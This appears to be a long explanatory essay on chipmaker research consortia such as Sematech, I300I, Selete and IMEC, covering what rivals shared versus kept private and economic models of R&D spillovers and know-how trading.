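Sematech's largest research effort was in lithography, where it spent $145 million between 1988 and 1992, mainly on work with two suppliers. One was GCA, a subsidiary of General Signal that made steppers, which project the circuit pattern onto one small area of the wafer at a time until the wafer is full. GCA had once been a leading supplier, but Nikon had taken much of its market over the previous ten years.

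Sematech began with the AutoStep 200, a stepper that GCA already sold. It bought fourteen and invited members to propose ways to test them. It chose four companies, IBM, Advanced Micro Devices, Motorola and National Semiconductor, and put the machines in their factories. The chipmakers provided the space, staff and production lines. This avoided the problem that Moore described, because the steppers ran in real factories at high volume.

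The chipmakers reported to Sematech on how the machines performed and how well GCA supported them, and Sematech used the information in a second project to develop GCA's next stepper, the XLS. As GAO describes it, this arrangement did not require IBM to tell Advanced Micro Devices what it was printing or how the lithography fitted into the rest of its process, so each company could keep its recipe to itself.

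After the test, a member could buy its steppers at their depreciated value. IBM bought its four for $2.3 million in total. Advanced Micro Devices leased two and gave two back. GAO thought in 1992 that Motorola and National Semiconductor would probably buy theirs.

The XLS was more troubled. GAO interviewed seven senior engineers and managers from member companies in early 1991 for *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991). At the time, the project was behind schedule and the machine still had lens problems. All seven were unsure whether GCA would ever sell enough steppers to compete in the world market. Three feared that the delay would cause GCA to miss the period when chipmakers were choosing machines for their next factories. Three others were a little more hopeful, saying that Sematech had given GCA some chance of recovery when it previously had none.

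A year later, Digital Equipment had chosen the XLS for a new factory making 0.5-micron chips, and at least two other members had bought a version that used shorter-wavelength light to print finer lines, to develop processes for 0.35 microns. But Japanese companies held more than 80 per cent of the world stepper market in 1991, and these few orders were not enough to save GCA, which General Signal closed in 1993.

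GCA's closure showed a weakness in the new approach. Members had agreed to share the cost of improving a machine, but each still decided alone which machines to buy, and Advanced Micro Devices returned two steppers it had helped to test. Changing steppers is also expensive because a chipmaker's engineers must adjust a recipe they developed on another toolmaker's machine. Keeping recipes private made joint work on tools possible, but it probably also made it harder for a rescued toolmaker to win back its customers.

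The other lithography supplier, Silicon Valley Group, started late because it was buying Perkin-Elmer's lithography business when Sematech was trying to sign the contract. It announced a machine for 0.35-micron chips in June 1992. An executive GAO interviewed in 1991 had thought the machine's unusual design might give the United States a leading supplier even if GCA failed.

### Sharing one step at a time

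Some of Sematech's smaller projects worked better. Texas Instruments reported that a new wafer clamp on Applied Materials' tungsten deposition machines had halved the number of defects on the wafers. A better clamp can help any factory that owns the machine, whatever chips it makes, and a chipmaker that installs one learns nothing about how other owners use their machines. Sematech estimated that improvements to another tungsten machine, made by Genus, would save more than $2 million a year for each machine in full use.

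In another project, the members had to settle a disagreement over a different Silicon Valley Group machine, which coats wafers with light-sensitive material and develops them after printing. Several chipmakers had asked for their own modifications, and the company was trying to develop 28 new subsystems at once. A team at Sematech ranked the requests, and the ten most important were built into a standard machine. This cut development time by nine months. Each customer gave up some of its special features and let its rivals see what it had asked for, which revealed much less than a recipe would have.

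Sematech also shared processes, as long as they covered a single step. A Navy laboratory that had sent staff to work on the XLS stepper planned to use Sematech's 0.5-micron lithography process for it, along with Sematech's procedure for checking a new machine before putting it into production. GAO expected this to save the laboratory substantial time and money. The lithography process covered only how to print a pattern well with that stepper, so the laboratory's engineers still had to work out the other steps and make them all fit together.

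Sematech wrote this division into its objectives for 1993 to 1997. It would provide "unit processes" (processes for single steps) and general manufacturing methods, which members would fit into their own "proprietary process flows". It had turned out that members wanted to protect their combination of steps, but most of the single steps could be shared. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) concluded in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that the new objectives were more modest than the original ones but had produced significant tangible results.

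### Whom the new line served

Smaller chipmakers objected to Sematech's terms from the beginning. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of 1 million dollars a year and a maximum of 15 million, so a company with sales of 20 million dollars would have paid 5 per cent of them, while one with sales of 3 billion would have paid half of 1 per cent. Irwin and Klenow report that executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers to work in Austin for a year or more. Even if they had joined, they might have had little influence on the research.

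In 1992, GAO interviewed executives of ten American chipmakers outside the consortium, and most said they had stayed out mainly because of the cost. The ten companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all. Some critics also complained that Sematech often gave contracts to large suppliers. Six of the 31 supplier executives interviewed in 1990 thought its programmes would help only companies with contracts.

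Sematech replied that its new direction helped outsiders more than the old one would have. A recipe developed in Austin would have gone to members first, but a toolmaker with a better stepper wants to sell it to as many customers as it can. Five of the ten outside executives did say that Sematech was improving the American industry's competitive position to at least a moderate extent. Sematech also defended its dues, saying that every member had one vote on the board and that the upper limit on payments kept the largest companies from dominating.

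This reply is partly fair, but members had less reason to pay as outsiders gained more. The president of VLSI Research, a firm that tracked the industry, warned that Sematech would have a free-rider problem unless it gave its members some specific advantage. Sematech at first let only members buy the improved machines for a year, then relaxed the rule in 1991 because toolmakers needed to sell worldwide to survive. Rockwell, a member, pointed out that Japanese chipmakers could now buy the improved American machines too, and were better at using them. Putting their joint work into tools had kept members from leaking their recipes to one another, but it also let any company that bought the tools benefit from that work.

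Members had equal votes but were not equal in practice. The number of engineers a company could send to Austin generally depended on how much it paid, and ranged from 3 to 27 in 1989. Five of the seven executives interviewed in 1991 said that personal contact was the best way to bring Sematech's results into their own companies. A firm with 27 engineers in Austin was therefore likely to bring back more of those results than a firm with three.

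Some members also thought that the new line favoured companies with different needs. Harris and LSI Logic told GAO in 1992 that they had not received the returns they expected. Both had joined for the original plan to raise yields and cut costs through better manufacturing methods, and cared less about helping suppliers develop the next generation of machines. A better method can help a factory that is already running, but many new machines are useful only to a company that is building or re-equipping a factory, which was becoming very expensive. Intel put the cost of a new DRAM factory at 360 million dollars in 1990–91 and 720 million in 1993–94. According to Benzmiller, IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments had been most interested in better equipment from the start, and Sematech ended up focusing on it.

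The returns that members reported did not follow a clear pattern by size, however. NCR, which was far smaller than IBM, said Sematech's programmes had brought new technology into its manufacturing 9 to 12 months sooner. Texas Instruments and AT&T, two of the larger members, said they had broken even or better on their yearly contributions only in 1991.

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris followed a year later. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that Sematech had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips towards giving cash to equipment companies. But in early 1994 the press reported that AT&T, one of the largest members, had also reserved the right to leave. By keeping its SRAM recipe to itself, AT&T had helped to show why the original plan would not work.

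## What exactly did chipmakers share, and what rules protected the rest?

By the end of the 1990s, the largest chipmakers in America, Europe and Asia still would not show one another their recipes, but they had agreed on the next wafer size and a common way of handling it, tested machines together, published a joint forecast and pooled money for university research. Each of these activities was closely related to something every firm kept to itself, and the table shows the two side by side.

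| Layer | Shared among rivals | Kept inside each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers and machine interfaces | Wafer diameter, carrier boxes, loading heights, formats for factory software | Process recipes and the choice of machines |
| Measurement | Reference materials, test methods, anonymous performance figures | Yields and defect records under the firm's own name |
| Machine tests | Reliability tests, the cost-of-ownership formula | Settings on the firm's own line, and the figures it put into the formula |
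| Roadmap | Technical needs, target dates, unsolved problems | Solutions, product designs, customers' plans |
| University science | Published findings, patent licences, trained graduates | Process integration, meaning how a firm fits new steps into a working recipe |

### Wafer size and the machines around it

Chips get cheaper when more of them fit on a wafer, because many process steps cost about the same whatever the wafer's size. Going from 200 to 300 millimetre wafers gives about 2.6 times as many chips of the same design, according to Ham and colleagues. The area grows only 2.25 times, and the rest of the gain comes from wasting less silicon at the wafer's round edge.

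A single company had led each of the two previous moves to a larger wafer, Intel to 150 millimetres and IBM to 200. The leader bought or made the test wafers, helped toolmakers pay for new machines and promised to buy the ones that worked. People at both companies told Ham and colleagues that this had cost them more than the head start was worth. Intel's first 150-millimetre factory took two years longer than expected to reach full production, and a former IBM engineer called the company's experience a "fiasco". Rivals could wait and buy the machines after Intel or IBM had paid to find their faults.

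Developing the machines for 300-millimetre wafers would probably cost more than 10 billion dollars, against about 1 billion for the previous size, and no company wanted to go first. In late 1995 Sematech set up the International 300mm Initiative, or I300I, with thirteen chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. A few months later ten Japanese companies founded their own consortium, Selete. For the first time, the leading chipmakers agreed on standards before any of them had moved to the new size.

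Most of the standards covered how a machine connects to the rest of the factory. Wafers travel between machines in carriers, and chipmakers had used ten different carrier systems for 200-millimetre wafers. Machines also differed in the height, depth and direction of their loading points, so a chipmaker had to build adapters or buy from fewer suppliers. The move to 300-millimetre wafers would make these problems worse, because wafers that large and fragile need more automation to move them. Members of the two consortia agreed to accept only two carrier systems and told toolmakers to support both. Chipmakers could agree on details like loading height without revealing their recipes to rivals.

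Even so, a few leading Japanese companies still believed they needed unique production equipment to set their products apart, wrote the director of the Japanese industry group that founded Selete. The group had turned down an invitation to join I300I, and he gave distance, language and a difference in philosophy as the reasons. Toolmakers were also less keen on standards than their customers, since a supplier would rather sell something that its competitors do not. They went along because they relied on chipmakers for technical guidance and because these customers bought most of the world's chipmaking machines.

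The chipmakers had more trouble with the timetable than with the carriers. In November 1997 they still predicted that seven 300-millimetre pilot lines would be running in 1998, but by that summer none were. Engineers had learned to print finer lines on the old wafers sooner than expected, and a slump in chip sales left companies with factories they could not fill. Toolmakers had already spent an estimated 4 billion dollars. Those that had kept to the chipmakers' schedule, at 25 million dollars or more for each machine, were worse off than those that had ignored it, because they could expect few sales before 2002. Ham and colleagues concluded that an industry-wide plan can increase risk, since every firm may rely on the same wrong forecast.

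Gordon Moore acknowledged the suppliers' complaint at the National Research Council symposium. He still thought the industry had to change wafer sizes in "lock step", because toolmakers could not afford to develop new generations of machines for both sizes.

Sematech's members also agreed on a standard for factory software, so that programs from different suppliers could work together. According to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, user groups from the member companies drew up the specifications, and Sematech put them online and trained independent suppliers to use them. Factory software handles a company's recipes, but a shared standard for exchanging data does not reveal them.

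A standards committee can unknowingly write a patented method into a standard, and the patent's owner can then demand fees from everyone who complies. SEMI, the trade association of equipment and materials suppliers, therefore requires people who work on its standards to tell their group about any relevant patented technology that isn't confidential. The exemption for confidential technology lets a firm join a committee without having to reveal inventions it has not yet made public.

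### Measurements and tests

Two companies cannot agree on whether a machine leaves too much dust on a wafer unless their instruments give matching measurements. NIST, the federal measurement agency, supplied chipmakers with reference materials for calibrating instruments, including glass plates with lines of certified width and tiny plastic spheres of certified diameter. An engineer can scatter the spheres on a clean wafer and check whether a scanner measures their size correctly. Chipmakers can all use the same kind of spheres without telling one another how much dust they find on their own wafers.

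I300I and Selete went on to set common performance targets for machines, covering 15 types of tool at the 250-nanometre stage (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micron) by December 1997 and 17 more at 180 nanometres by June 1998. Sharing the tests was harder. Each consortium ran long reliability trials, called "marathon" and "ironman" tests, which cost about 1 million dollars apiece. Running each test once for both groups would have saved a lot of money, but they ran the tests differently and took two years to agree on some form of joint ironman test.

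Part of the difficulty was that Selete tested more than I300I, which checked a machine on a single step, often at the supplier's own site. Selete's engineers built parts of devices with a fully specified recipe and measured them electrically, which helped them judge how a machine would work with the steps around it. Such tests are more useful to a chipmaker, but they are also closer to the process integration that firms keep private. Selete could run them because the devices were test structures and the recipe was for the consortium's use.

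Sematech's **cost-of-ownership model** was probably the simplest thing chipmakers shared. It estimates what a machine costs over its whole life, including service and maintenance, and a basic version fits on one line:

cost per wafer = (purchase price + running costs) ÷ wafers processed

Suppose that two etching machines each handle 40 wafers an hour, last five years and cost 300,000 dollars a year to run. The first costs 2 million dollars and works 60 per cent of the time, so it processes about 1.05 million wafers at 3.33 dollars each. The second costs 2.8 million dollars but works 85 per cent of the time, so it processes about 1.49 million wafers at 2.89 dollars each. Production managers could use the model to argue against buying the machine with the lowest purchase price. Intel estimated that using the model had more than halved the operating costs of one etching machine made by Lam Research.

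A chipmaker can use the formula without revealing the figures it puts in, but companies could share even some of those figures once Sematech removed the names. Members submitted about 50 measures of their performance for what Sematech called **blind benchmarking**, and each could recognise its own results but not anyone else's. One company learned that its electricity cost more than everyone else's and used this to persuade its supplier to charge less. Others discovered that they were behind. Sematech had so few members that some could probably guess whose results were whose, so the method is better suited to sharing electricity costs than the yield of a new product.

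Chipmakers also compared whole industries instead of individual companies. Moore recalled that American firms were getting 80 to 90 per cent of their wafers safely to the end of the production line, while Japanese firms, according to the available data, were getting 98 per cent. Such averages were mildly embarrassing to the American firms but did not reveal how any one of them was doing.

### The roadmap

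Chipmakers also shared long-term technology goals. In 1984 SRC, the industry's university research consortium, set goals for 1994 that included features 0.25 microns wide. Industry, government and academic researchers drew up a more ambitious plan in 1991, and in 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association took over the work with its National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Gordon Moore was the first chairman of the committee in charge, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits Sematech with a central part in drawing up the roadmap alongside SRC. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a doctoral thesis on the industry's institutions, follows this history to its end.

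The roadmap covered 15 years in three-year steps and listed what the industry would need at each step, such as the size of transistors and of whole chips. It did not specify how to meet those needs. The 1998 edition labeled several problems "no known solutions". One was that the insulating layer in a transistor was becoming so thin that electrons would pass straight through it. Chipmakers lose little by admitting to a physical limit they all face. They later dealt with this one by changing the insulating material, and each had to make the new material work in its own process.

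Microprocessor makers tried to beat the roadmap's dates. Khan found that the critical dimension of their transistors, the gate length, shrank faster than projected in any edition because the makers were competing fiercely on speed. So a company could help write the roadmap without revealing when it would move its own factory to the next stage or which customers were waiting for the chips. The common schedule also helped toolmakers and materials suppliers, who needed to know what to develop long before anyone placed an order.

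Forecasts in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors could be badly wrong. The 2003 edition projected that chip speeds would rise from about 3 gigahertz to about 53 by 2018. Power consumption stopped designers far short of that, and they began putting several processors on each chip instead.

A second drawback was that the roadmap drew attention away from work it didn't cover. SRC rearranged its research programmes to match the chapters of the 1994 edition, and professors cited problems listed in the roadmap in their grant applications. Khan argues that this pulled university research towards the industry's most pressing short-term needs. International SEMATECH, the consortium's later form, likewise described its programmes for 2000 in terms of what its members needed to stay on the roadmap. By then the associations of Europe, Japan and Korea were co-sponsoring the roadmap,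 after a first round of international talks that changed more than half of the previous year's figures.

### University science

SRC needed professors to take an interest in chip manufacturing, which few of them studied at first, so it named one of its programmes "Manufacturing Sciences", partly to make the subject sound respectable to academics. By the early 2000s, SRC had channelled about 30 million dollars a year of the industry's money into universities for some 15 years. In the late 1990s, chipmakers, toolmakers and the federal government together added a set of university centres where professors had more say over the research questions.

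Chipmakers had a growing reason to buy science this way. Moore explained that companies could not capture the full benefit of risky long-term research and could no longer afford big central laboratories to do it. IBM, for example, spent decades on the basic research needed to replace aluminium wiring with copper. Within a few years of its success, other firms were using copper too, including many that had never done basic research on it. Khan attributes this speed partly to the consortia, which helped technology move between companies.

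Knowledge of how to fit a new material into an existing process did not transfer as easily. A professor can publish how copper behaves in a narrow trench, but a chipmaker still has to find out which of its other process steps the copper will disrupt. SRC's members could jointly fund research on how materials behave because each expected to work out how to use them in its own process alone.

### Who owned the results

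Consortium contracts distinguish **background intellectual property**, the inventions and know-how a member owned before joining a project, from **foreground intellectual property**, which the project itself produces. A member normally keeps its background and shares some rights in the foreground. But foreground is often useless without the background it builds on, as the other members found when AT&T kept control of its memory recipe.

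Sematech's agreement with the government made the same distinction. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding* of May 1988 required Sematech to pass technology to its members as quickly as it could, but only technology that it had "developed and owned", so the requirement did not cover a recipe that a member had lent. The department could use Sematech's inventions and trade secrets as if it were a member and could give them to its contractors for defence work, but it could not give them to anyone for commercial use.

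Sematech's general counsel, Bob Falstad, explained its patent rules to Dunn (1997), in *Sematech's burgeoning patents may be future revenue generator*. Sematech owned inventions made by its own employees, while a member company owned those made by engineers it had on loan to Sematech. In both cases, every member received a royalty-free licence. A member could also license its patents to outsiders, but could not use such a deal to shut out the other members, which had helped to pay for the joint work. These rules gave companies some reason to let their engineers invent things in Austin.

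Non-members got access to Sematech's results later than members, if at all. Mayer (1989), in *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects*, the first report of the consortium's federal advisory council, expected that Sematech might in time license its patents to non-members. Sematech's board had to approve any such licence, and by January 1997 it had not granted one. The consortium held about 70 patents and used them only to keep others from blocking its members' use of their joint work. Members' real advantage over outsiders was earlier access, as it had been with the improved machines that only they could buy for the first year.

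Sematech patented only about a third of the inventions that its researchers reported in a typical year. One of Falstad's tests for patenting an invention was whether Sematech could detect someone else using it. Methods for running a process step are usually safer as secrets, because a patent would publish the method and a rival's use of it would leave little trace in the finished chip.

Sematech's foreign members faced extra restrictions because of its earlier federal funding. When Sematech admitted foreign companies to its international subsidiary in 1998, politicians worried that knowledge paid for by American taxpayers would go abroad. The foreign members needed written permission to use unpublished data from the federally funded years and had no guaranteed right to license the older patents.

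### IMEC's four tiers

IMEC, a research institute in Leuven that the Flemish government founded in 1984, shared some results widely and others with almost nobody. *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems* (Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues, 2013) describes its rules in detail. Two of the five authors had held senior posts at IMEC, so the paper is an insiders' account of how the system should work.

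IMEC sorts research by its distance from the market. It works with universities on research that is 8 to 15 years away, with several companies in shared programmes on research that is 3 to 8 years away, and with one company at a time on research that is 2 or 3 years away. To join a shared programme, a company pays an entrance fee and an annual fee, sends engineers to Leuven and signs a contract with IMEC but not with the other partners. IMEC contributes intellectual property from its earlier research, called background, and the contract assigns the programme's results, called foreground, to one of four tiers.

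| Tier | Who does the work | Who owns the result | Who else may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | IMEC's researchers alone | IMEC | Partners, under licence |
| R1 | IMEC with a partner's engineers | IMEC and that partner | Other partners whose contracts cover it |
| R1* | IMEC with a partner's engineers | IMEC and that partner | Only the partners that the co-developer accepts |
| R2 | IMEC for one partner, which pays the whole cost | That partner | Nobody |

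One programme studied insulating materials that let signals travel faster through a chip. Chipmakers took part, along with several equipment companies that each used a different mixture. Everyone received the general findings about how such materials behave, which were R1. Results on how a particular mixture performed were R1*, because they went to the company that owned it and not to the other equipment companies. In another programme, partners learned together how to make the vertical connections between stacked chips. Some then paid IMEC for R2 work to adapt the method to their own wafers.

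Partners also receive only what they need. A toolmaker gets results about its own kind of machine, while a company that designs chips but outsources production gets little about manufacturing processes. Every licence is non-exclusive, and a partner cannot pass it on. According to Ryckaert and Van den Broeck (2008), in *IMEC Industrial Affiliation Program (IIAP) as IPR model*, IMEC also wants to stop partners from blocking one another with patents and to leave its researchers free to publish.

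This arrangement is easier to run than Sematech's because IMEC sells no chips, so chipmakers can discuss their plans with it without revealing them to a competitor. Each contract is also separate, so fourteen companies don't have to agree on one line between shared and private work. In return, IMEC keeps rights in most of the foreground, which becomes the background for its next programme and gives companies a reason to come back.

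The tiers protect know-how less well. An R2 result belongs to one company, but the IMEC researchers who helped produce it go back to working with that company's rivals. They can keep a number or a drawing confidential, but they will find it harder to forget which approach failed.

### Engineers on loan and machines under test

Sematech had the same difficulty with the engineers it borrowed, on a larger scale. About 220 of its 650 to 700 staff were on loan, for 6 to 30 months. The consortium wanted these engineers to talk, because they took its results back to their employers. One engineer in the lithography programme recalled that he was also responsible for getting the necessary information to member companies interested in lithography. The employers wanted their engineers to learn a lot and reveal little, and each employer decided how much its engineers could say.

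Some engineers sent to Sematech pushed their own companies' favourite projects, whether or not these fitted the research plan, and Sematech set up an investment council to judge such proposals. William Spencer told a National Academies workshop that companies had to reward returning engineers with a promotion or a bonus, because competitors knew who the best ones were and would otherwise hire them. An engineer who left for a competitor would take both the consortium's knowledge and the employer's secrets.

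IMEC draws the boundary partly by where the work is done. Foreground is what its own researchers and visiting engineers produce at IMEC through the programme, so work that a partner does in its own laboratory remains the partner's. This rule is easier to check than one about subject matter, because engineers know where they produced a result.

Toolmakers also needed protection from one another. When Sematech turned to improving machines, rival toolmakers worried that their designs would leak if they all tested in the same clean room. Sematech moved most of these projects to the toolmakers' own sites and generally let them own the results. I300I copied this arrangement. It sent its engineers to where the machines were and claimed no ownership of inventions from its tests.

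At first, Selete tested every machine in one laboratory it had set up at a Hitachi site, and it expected to share patents on any improvements its engineers suggested. An executive at a large American toolmaker told Ham and colleagues that the firm had held back its most important machine until Selete added safeguards. Selete put temporary barriers between similar machines and began testing some at the suppliers' plants. One of Selete's leaders, however, said he knew of no supplier that had been reluctant to take part.

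As machines came to use more software, companies also had to separate their information inside each machine, because a modern tool may store a chipmaker's recipe next to the toolmaker's control data. The Indian technology site CIOL reported on guidelines from Sematech's manufacturing subsidiary, which asked chipmakers to identify the information that belonged to the process and toolmakers to identify what belonged to the machine. The guidelines also called for non-disclosure agreements, controls on who could see what, and the removal of all private information from a machine at the end of its life, since a resold machine might otherwise still contain a chipmaker's recipe.

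### How the line moved

Toolmakers gradually took over knowledge that chipmakers once held. Chipmakers originally built their own equipment, and independent American suppliers appeared only in the 1970s. By the late 1990s Applied Materials, the large American toolmaker, was running tests its customers used to run. David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, told the symposium where Moore spoke that equipment companies were becoming more involved in developing process modules, groups of steps that work together.

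Chipmakers came to share more of the individual steps in this way, though they now paid for them through the price of a machine instead of consortium dues. Companies still kept secrets, including in the equipment business, where an engineer told Ham and colleagues that small adjustments to machines were among the most valuable intellectual property. Toolmakers are as reluctant to share those adjustments with competitors as chipmakers are to share their recipes. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, standard equipment also helped split the industry into companies that only design chips and others that manufacture for them.

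The number of chipmakers with leading-edge plants fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015, according to VLSI Research figures that Khan cites, as fewer could afford the newest factories. Each remaining firm would have had to pay a larger share of any joint programme and would have known exactly which few rivals would benefit.

Chipmakers accordingly shared less. A consortium formed to move the industry to 450-millimetre wafers stalled after Intel and Samsung withdrew, and chipmakers still use 300-millimetre ones. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC each bought shares in ASML, the Dutch company developing the next generation of lithography machines, instead of working mainly through a consortium. Sematech stopped operating as a separate organisation in the mid-2010s, and a research centre in Albany, New York, absorbed what was left. The Semiconductor Industry Association sponsored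 its last roadmap in 2016. By then the companies were trying to improve chips in several different ways, so a single list of needs and dates no longer suited them all.

Chipmakers kept paying for outside research but increasingly chose the projects themselves. SRC let members earmark money for particular projects, and companies hired IMEC in much the same way. Khan describes this as part of the collaborative system turning into private contract research. Leten and colleagues had expected a similar shift, with IMEC's partners wanting less R1 and more R1* and R2, because research on specialised chips is closer to the market than research on making all transistors smaller.

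The US *CHIPS and Science Act* of 2022 set aside about 11 billion dollars for research and development and called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where government and industry would work together. CSIS expected the centre to resemble Sematech, with a central laboratory and regional partners, but to cover far more subjects, including some, such as design software, that Sematech had left out. It warned that the plan for the centre to support itself within five years was a potentially fatal weakness, since IMEC still got a quarter of its budget from public funds after 40 years.

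Natcast, the non-profit that was to run the centre, published its membership fees in late 2024. *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) based charges on revenue for chip companies and on federal research spending for universities. Members would get a discount of 66 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in 2026, then pay in full from 2027. A large research university, for example, would pay 16,500 dollars in 2025 and 50,000 in 2027.

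Natcast did not get that far. In August 2025 the Commerce Department declared its agreement with Natcast invalid, arguing that the previous administration had set up the company unlawfully. The department took back up to $7.4 billion and put NIST in charge of the centre.

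## Which research is worth pooling, and did pooling pay?

Chipmakers paid for joint research for about two decades before they came to prefer research that each could direct alone. Economists have a fairly clear theory of when pooling research helps rivals, but their evidence on whether members of the Sematech consortium got their money's worth is weaker than Sematech's reputation suggests.

### When rivals should decide together

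A **spillover** is the share of the benefit from one firm's research that reaches its rivals without payment. Spillovers discourage research because a firm bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. They also give rivals a reason to fund research together.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, wrote an influential model of this problem, with ESPRIT, MCC and Japan's VLSI project as their examples. In the model, two firms sell the same product. They choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. They may agree on the research, but they compete when it comes to selling. The price falls as the two firms produce more:

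price = a − b × total output

Research lowers the cost of making each unit, and so does a rival's research, to a lesser extent:

firm 1's unit cost = c − x₁ − βx₂

Here c is the unit cost without any research, x₁ and x₂ are how much each firm's research cuts its own unit cost, and β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. If β is 0.2 and firm 2 cuts its own unit cost by one dollar, firm 1's falls by 20 cents. Research costs each firm γx²/2, so each further cut costs more than the last.

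Suppose firm 2 makes a discovery that cuts its unit cost by one dollar. Firm 1's unit cost falls by β dollars for free, but it now faces a competitor with lower costs. In this model, a fall in a firm's own cost raises its sales twice as much as an equal fall in its rival's cost lowers them. Firm 1 therefore sells more only if 2β is greater than 1, meaning more than half of the benefit leaks to it.

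Firms that decide separately ignore this effect on each other, and firms that decide together take it into account. When little leaks, joint planners see that much of their research only takes sales from one another, so they do less of it. When a lot leaks, they see that each firm's research helps both, so they do more. The research per firm is:

deciding separately: x = (a − c)(2 − β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

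deciding together: x = (a − c)(1 + β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The formulas give the same answer when β is 0.5, and joint decisions lead to more research only when β is higher. The table shows an example with a = 20, c = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Spillover | Research decisions | Research per firm (x) | Unit cost | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separate | 2.63 | 6.84 | 11.23 | 12.31 |
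| 0.2 | Joint | 1.59 | 8.10 | 12.06 | 13.23 |
| 0.8 | Separate | 1.75 | 6.84 | 11.23 | 16.16 |
| 0.8 | Joint | 3.13 | 4.38 | 9.58 | 17.36 |

The firms earn more by deciding together whether the spillover is 0.2 or 0.8, but their customers gain only at 0.8. At 0.2, the firms cut their research by 40 per cent and the price goes up. Rivals' eagerness to do research together is therefore poor evidence that the public will benefit, although NIST once accepted it as evidence that the research was precompetitive.

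The example also gives a reason to limit cooperation to research. If the two firms with a spillover of 0.8 agreed on output as well, they would do even more research, 3.78 each, but they would restrict production and the price would be 11.60, higher than if they had not cooperated at all. American firms seldom cooperated on production. They formed 575 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1994, mostly for research on processes, according to *Collaborative R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. Congress extended legal protection to joint production in 1993, but the magazine could find only three joint production ventures in the Justice Department's filings after that.

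### Paying for a shared laboratory

In the table, firms that decide together leak only as much as before, but a consortium can also make its members share results. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, noted that an integrated laboratory with perfect communication would raise the spillover between its members to 1. They also expected generic, precompetitive research to leak more than applied development, and research to leak more easily between firms that make a standardised product.

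If the two firms in the example shared everything and still set their budgets jointly, each would do 4 units of research, the price would fall to 8 and each would earn a profit of 20. But if they shared everything and each set its own budget, each would do only 1.43 units, because it would wait for the other to pay. Their unit cost would be 7.14, higher than the 6.84 they reached when they worked separately with a spillover of 0.2.

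Flamm and Wang describe the same pattern across the theoretical literature, in which a joint laboratory with agreed funding produces the most useful research and one with voluntary funding produces the least. This is a good argument for compulsory dues like Sematech's. It also suggests that a consortium whose members can all see the results but choose how much to contribute may be worse than no consortium.

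The model has only two firms, both of which take part, and their efforts always add up, as if they never worked on the same problem. They also do all their research under one arrangement, whereas real consortium members pool some work and keep the rest to themselves. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both at once. In its model, the two kinds of research reinforce each other, and the joint share is between 20 and 80 per cent of the total, rising with the spillover.

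Chipmakers pooled less than that. Sematech's members paid dues of about 1 per cent of their chip sales when, according to Irwin and Klenow, they spent about 10 per cent of sales on research. The firms in Japan's VLSI project likewise put only a little over a tenth of the money into the joint laboratory. One likely reason is that a chipmaker's know-how often spreads less easily between firms than these models assume.

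### Leaky property

William Ouchi and M. K. Bolton divided intellectual property into three types, according to Dyer and Powell's *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures*. A firm can develop private property by itself because it can keep the benefit. Universities and government laboratories are the best places to develop public property, which anyone can use. **Leaky property** is in between, and it suits a consortium. A firm can keep it for a while, but rivals will soon copy it, so no single firm wants to pay for it, though a group might.

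The idea fits much of what chipmakers shared, and it explains why the research that suits a consortium falls between the most basic and the closest to a product. It helps less in deciding a particular case, because the engineers must guess how long a secret will last. Webre and AT&T, for example, disagreed about how easily manufacturing know-how leaks.

### Why engineers help their competitors

Engineers often make this judgement without any consortium. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. He chose the four largest firms, six others at random, and Quanex because people in the industry had told him it was unusual. Managers at every firm except Quanex said their engineers traded know-how with other mills, sometimes with direct rivals. Some firms trained a competitor's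 workers for free or sent people to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

The managers were describing their own firms' behaviour, and von Hippel could not check it independently. But their accounts were detailed and very similar, and they were clear that they weren't giving know-how away. They said engineers helped people who could help them later, and stopped if they got no help in return.

Von Hippel explained this with a calculation. Let R be what a firm earns from a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and let ΔR be the extra it earns if the partner doesn't have it. Two firms each start with a different piece. If both keep their secrets, each earns R + ΔR. If they trade, each has two pieces and earns 2R, so trading is better whenever R is greater than ΔR. If R is 10 and ΔR is 3, each firm earns 20 by trading and 13 by keeping its secret. If ΔR is 15, trading still earns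 each firm 20, but secrecy earns 25.

A firm would earn the most, 2R + ΔR, by taking its partner's know-how and giving none in return. But it can do that only once or twice before engineers at other firms stop sharing with it.

Von Hippel thought ΔR was small for most know-how, because any competent firm could work out the same thing with enough time and money. In one of his examples, an aerospace engineer was having trouble making a part precisely from a new composite material. He called someone he knew at a rival firm, which had already solved the problem, and got the answer. The rival saved him some work but gave up little, because the engineer's firm was already making the part, though with a lot of waste, and could have found the solution itself.

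Aerospace engineers stopped trading relevant know-how when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract, and started again after the government chose a winner. The know-how was the same, but a rival did not have time to develop it independently just before a bid, so ΔR rose.

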